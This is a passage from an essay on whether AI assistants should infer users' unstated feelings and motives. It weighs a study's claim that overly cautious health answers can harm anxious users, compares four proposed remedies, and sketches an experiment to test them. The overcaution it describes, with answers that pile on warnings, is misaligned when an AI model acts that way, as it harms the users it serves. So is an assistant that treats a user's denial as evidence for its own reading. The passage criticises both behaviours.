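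A model can also act on a guess without voicing it. *Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that overly cautious answers to health questions can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example by encouraging them to keep checking for symptoms. It recommends that models infer from a user's wording that she may be anxious, and answer accordingly. If someone asks for the tenth time about a tiny risk, a calm answer with the actual odds is better than a list of warning signs, and the model needn't tell her that she is anxious.

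Their own test covered only 21 questions and three models, and two raters agreed only moderately about the replies. The user also can't correct a guess that the model doesn't state. If the model mistakes her illness for anxiety and leaves out the warning signs, she may not discover the error until she gets worse. The model should therefore use the guess to adjust its tone and emphasis, but still include any fact she would need if the guess were wrong.

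### Do the proposed remedies work?

Developers could tell a model to phrase its readings tentatively, invite the user to correct them, ask before interpreting, or follow only what the user said. No published experiment appears to have compared these four instructions, but related evidence and the threshold help developers judge them.

Models often hedge while still favoring one explanation. Tentative wording doesn't make that explanation more likely to be true, but it may make a wrong one less harmful. If "Maybe you are afraid of failing" did only as much harm when wrong as good when right, the threshold for saying it would fall from 75% to 50%. That would justify a claim that is 60% likely to be true, but not one that is 30% likely. A "maybe" is also uninformative if the model adds it to every claim.

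Inviting users to correct an interpretation helps only if they notice the error. In the experiment with inflated symptom scores, most students accepted the scores even though the researchers had encouraged doubts. An invitation is most useful to users who already know that the assistant is wrong. It also works only if the assistant drops the claim when a user denies it, rather than treating the denial as evidence for it.

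Asking first is the best of the four when the answer would change what the assistant does. But more questions would not be an improvement in themselves, because the three models that Baldo and colleagues tested already relied on questions far more than human clinicians did. The question also has to be open, and "What are you afraid will happen?" is not, because it assumes that the user is afraid.

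A model restricted to what the user explicitly said can't misattribute a motive. This restriction does almost no harm when the model is drafting a note, but if a user writes "I want to go away forever", failing to infer danger could lead to a death. A sensible rule would let a model infer danger from indirect signs and respond with a direct question or an offer of help, but require it not to speculate about ordinary motives unless the user asks.

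Researchers could compare the four instructions in an experiment. Volunteers who had recently made a difficult decision would first record their reasons privately, then discuss the decision with an assistant that followed one of the instructions, chosen at random. A fifth group would use an assistant with no special instruction. The researchers would count how many wrong readings each assistant offered and how many the volunteers corrected. A week later, they would ask the volunteers for their reasons again to see whether they had adopted any of the assistant's mistakes. They would then tell the volunteers what the study was about.
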